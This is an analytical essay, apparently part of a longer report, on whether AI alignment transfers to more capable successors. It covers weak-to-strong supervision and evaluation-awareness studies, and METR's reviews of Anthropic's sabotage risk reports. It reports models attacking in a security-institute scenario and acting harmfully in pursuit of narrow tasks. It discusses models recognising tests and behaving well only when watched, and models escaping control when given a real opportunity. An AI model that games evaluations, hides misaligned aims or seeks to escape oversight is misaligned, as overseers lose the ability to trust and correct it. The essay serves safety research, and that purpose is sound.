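If a company can align a new model afresh, the previous model's good values don't need to carry over. Soares allows for this, since he would count the problem as solved if people could either keep a system aligned through the turn or align it afterwards. On this view, work on weaker models isn't lost even if their own alignment turns out to be shallow.

Yudkowsky argues that the first methods people find are rarely the robust ones. His example is the activation function, which determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its inputs. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. Training sends an error signal back through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by that slope. Ignoring the strengths of the connections, two layers shrink the signal to a sixteenth at most, which is tolerable,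 but ten shrink it to less than a millionth, so the early layers hardly learn. A simpler function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the signal gets through. Yudkowsky fears that people will have to use the equivalent of sigmoids to align a superintelligence.

The example also supports the other side. The sigmoid fails in deep networks because of its slope, so a researcher who understood this could have predicted the failure without training one. Similarly, researchers who understood why an alignment method works might be able to predict where it will stop working.

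### What kind of result could transfer

Results from the window therefore differ in how far they could carry over:

| Result | What has to stay the same | How far it could transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A model behaves well | Its aims, its options and its beliefs about who is watching | To the same model in similar situations |
| A training method works | How models respond to that training | To later models, until one has an ability that defeats the method |
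| Researchers can read something in a model's internals | How the model represents it | To models of similar design, usually after new calibration |
| A theory explains why a method works | The theory's assumptions | As far as the assumptions hold, which people may be able to check in advance |

Most of the evidence companies publish about their models is of the first kind. Chen and colleagues' best training method against deception carried over to a larger model, but the training method that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model did not clearly carry over.

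In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran a controlled test of one method, weak supervision, across model sizes. They paired weak supervisors with stronger students from the GPT-4 family, using models that differed enormously in training compute, and measured how much of the performance gap each student closed. On standard language tasks, larger students closed more of the gap, often over half. On chess puzzles, larger students with the same supervisor closed a smaller share. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, students closed about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

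The same method got better with model size on one task and worse on another. It did poorly on human preferences, which are the closest of the three to what alignment requires. Each trend was fairly regular, so researchers could have extrapolated it to somewhat larger models, but they could not have predicted the chess result from the result for language tasks.

Reliably reading a model's internals would avoid some of these problems, because researchers could look for a hidden aim before the system could act on it. They would still need to know that a more capable system represents its aims in a similar way. Theories are the rarest of these results. Soares writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind about the sharp left turn, but nobody has such an understanding yet.

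### Whether alignment improves as models grow more capable

Some measurable behaviour has improved. When the UK AI Security Institute ran its scenario on newer Claude models, they attacked less than Mythos 5 had. They also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be in their aims, their ability to recognise a test, or both.

Known faults have also persisted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the institute's incident and three similar ones on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in documents about earlier models. More capable models could do more damage with the same faults. People can disagree about the cause of even a visible failure. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces in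 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this kind were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back.

Alignment is getting harder to measure as models grow. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). They trained simple classifiers to tell test prompts from ordinary use based on the models' internal activity. The classifiers did this better on larger models, and the improvement roughly followed a power law. This may partly be because larger models represent most distinctions more clearly, and a model that can recognise a test need not act on it. But the study suggests that the ability to recognise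 tests grows with scale and is not specific to one company's training.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken safety evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model has a 50 percent chance of failing any test it doesn't recognise. If the model can't recognise tests and passes ten of them, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.01 percent. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls only to about 6 percent. If it recognises all of them, the chance stays at 10 percent however many it passes.

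METR (2026) raised this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect a problem if the model knew it was being assessed. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether stronger AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models better aligned or just taught them to do well on the tests.

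### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's own risk ratings have changed little. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The company later rated the comparable risk from its July 2026 models as low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models and its alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". That possibility is close to Soares's worry, and experience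 with earlier models can't rule it out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and it drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

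This judgement is the most direct evidence from 2026 on whether safety carries over from a model to its successor. An aligned model might have an aligned successor, but if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its successor may not be safe, since it will be able to do more. If METR is right, most of the known safety of current models will disappear as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards replace it.

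Evaluators are also finding it harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended task. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR also failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own. The essay also cites the International AI Safety Report's finding of a widening gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe.

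### What tests below the threshold cannot show

More testing of current models would reduce some of this uncertainty. If a model completes 10,000 tasks without a failure, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000. But at that rate, an automated workforce doing 20 million tasks a day could still fail 6,000 times a day. This limit also applies only to the same model doing the same kind of task, and both would keep changing after the threshold.

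Staged tests cannot show what a system would do with a real opportunity to take control, however many are run, because a system clever enough to exploit a real opportunity may also be clever enough to recognize a staged one. An escape attempt in such a test is still important evidence, but good behavior is harder to interpret, since the model may be aligned, cautious, or too weak to see the opportunity.

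Tests of single models also provide little evidence about what happens when models build models for many generations with little human help. Researchers could study part of this by having small models train a long line of successors and checking whether their aims drift. This could expose faults in the process at little risk, but the small models would lack the abilities that worry Soares.

He says that seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might change his mind, though he can't specify those thresholds in advance. He also concedes that people have already seen most of the early warning signs he expects, so anyone those signs haven't convinced may remain unconvinced until it is too late.
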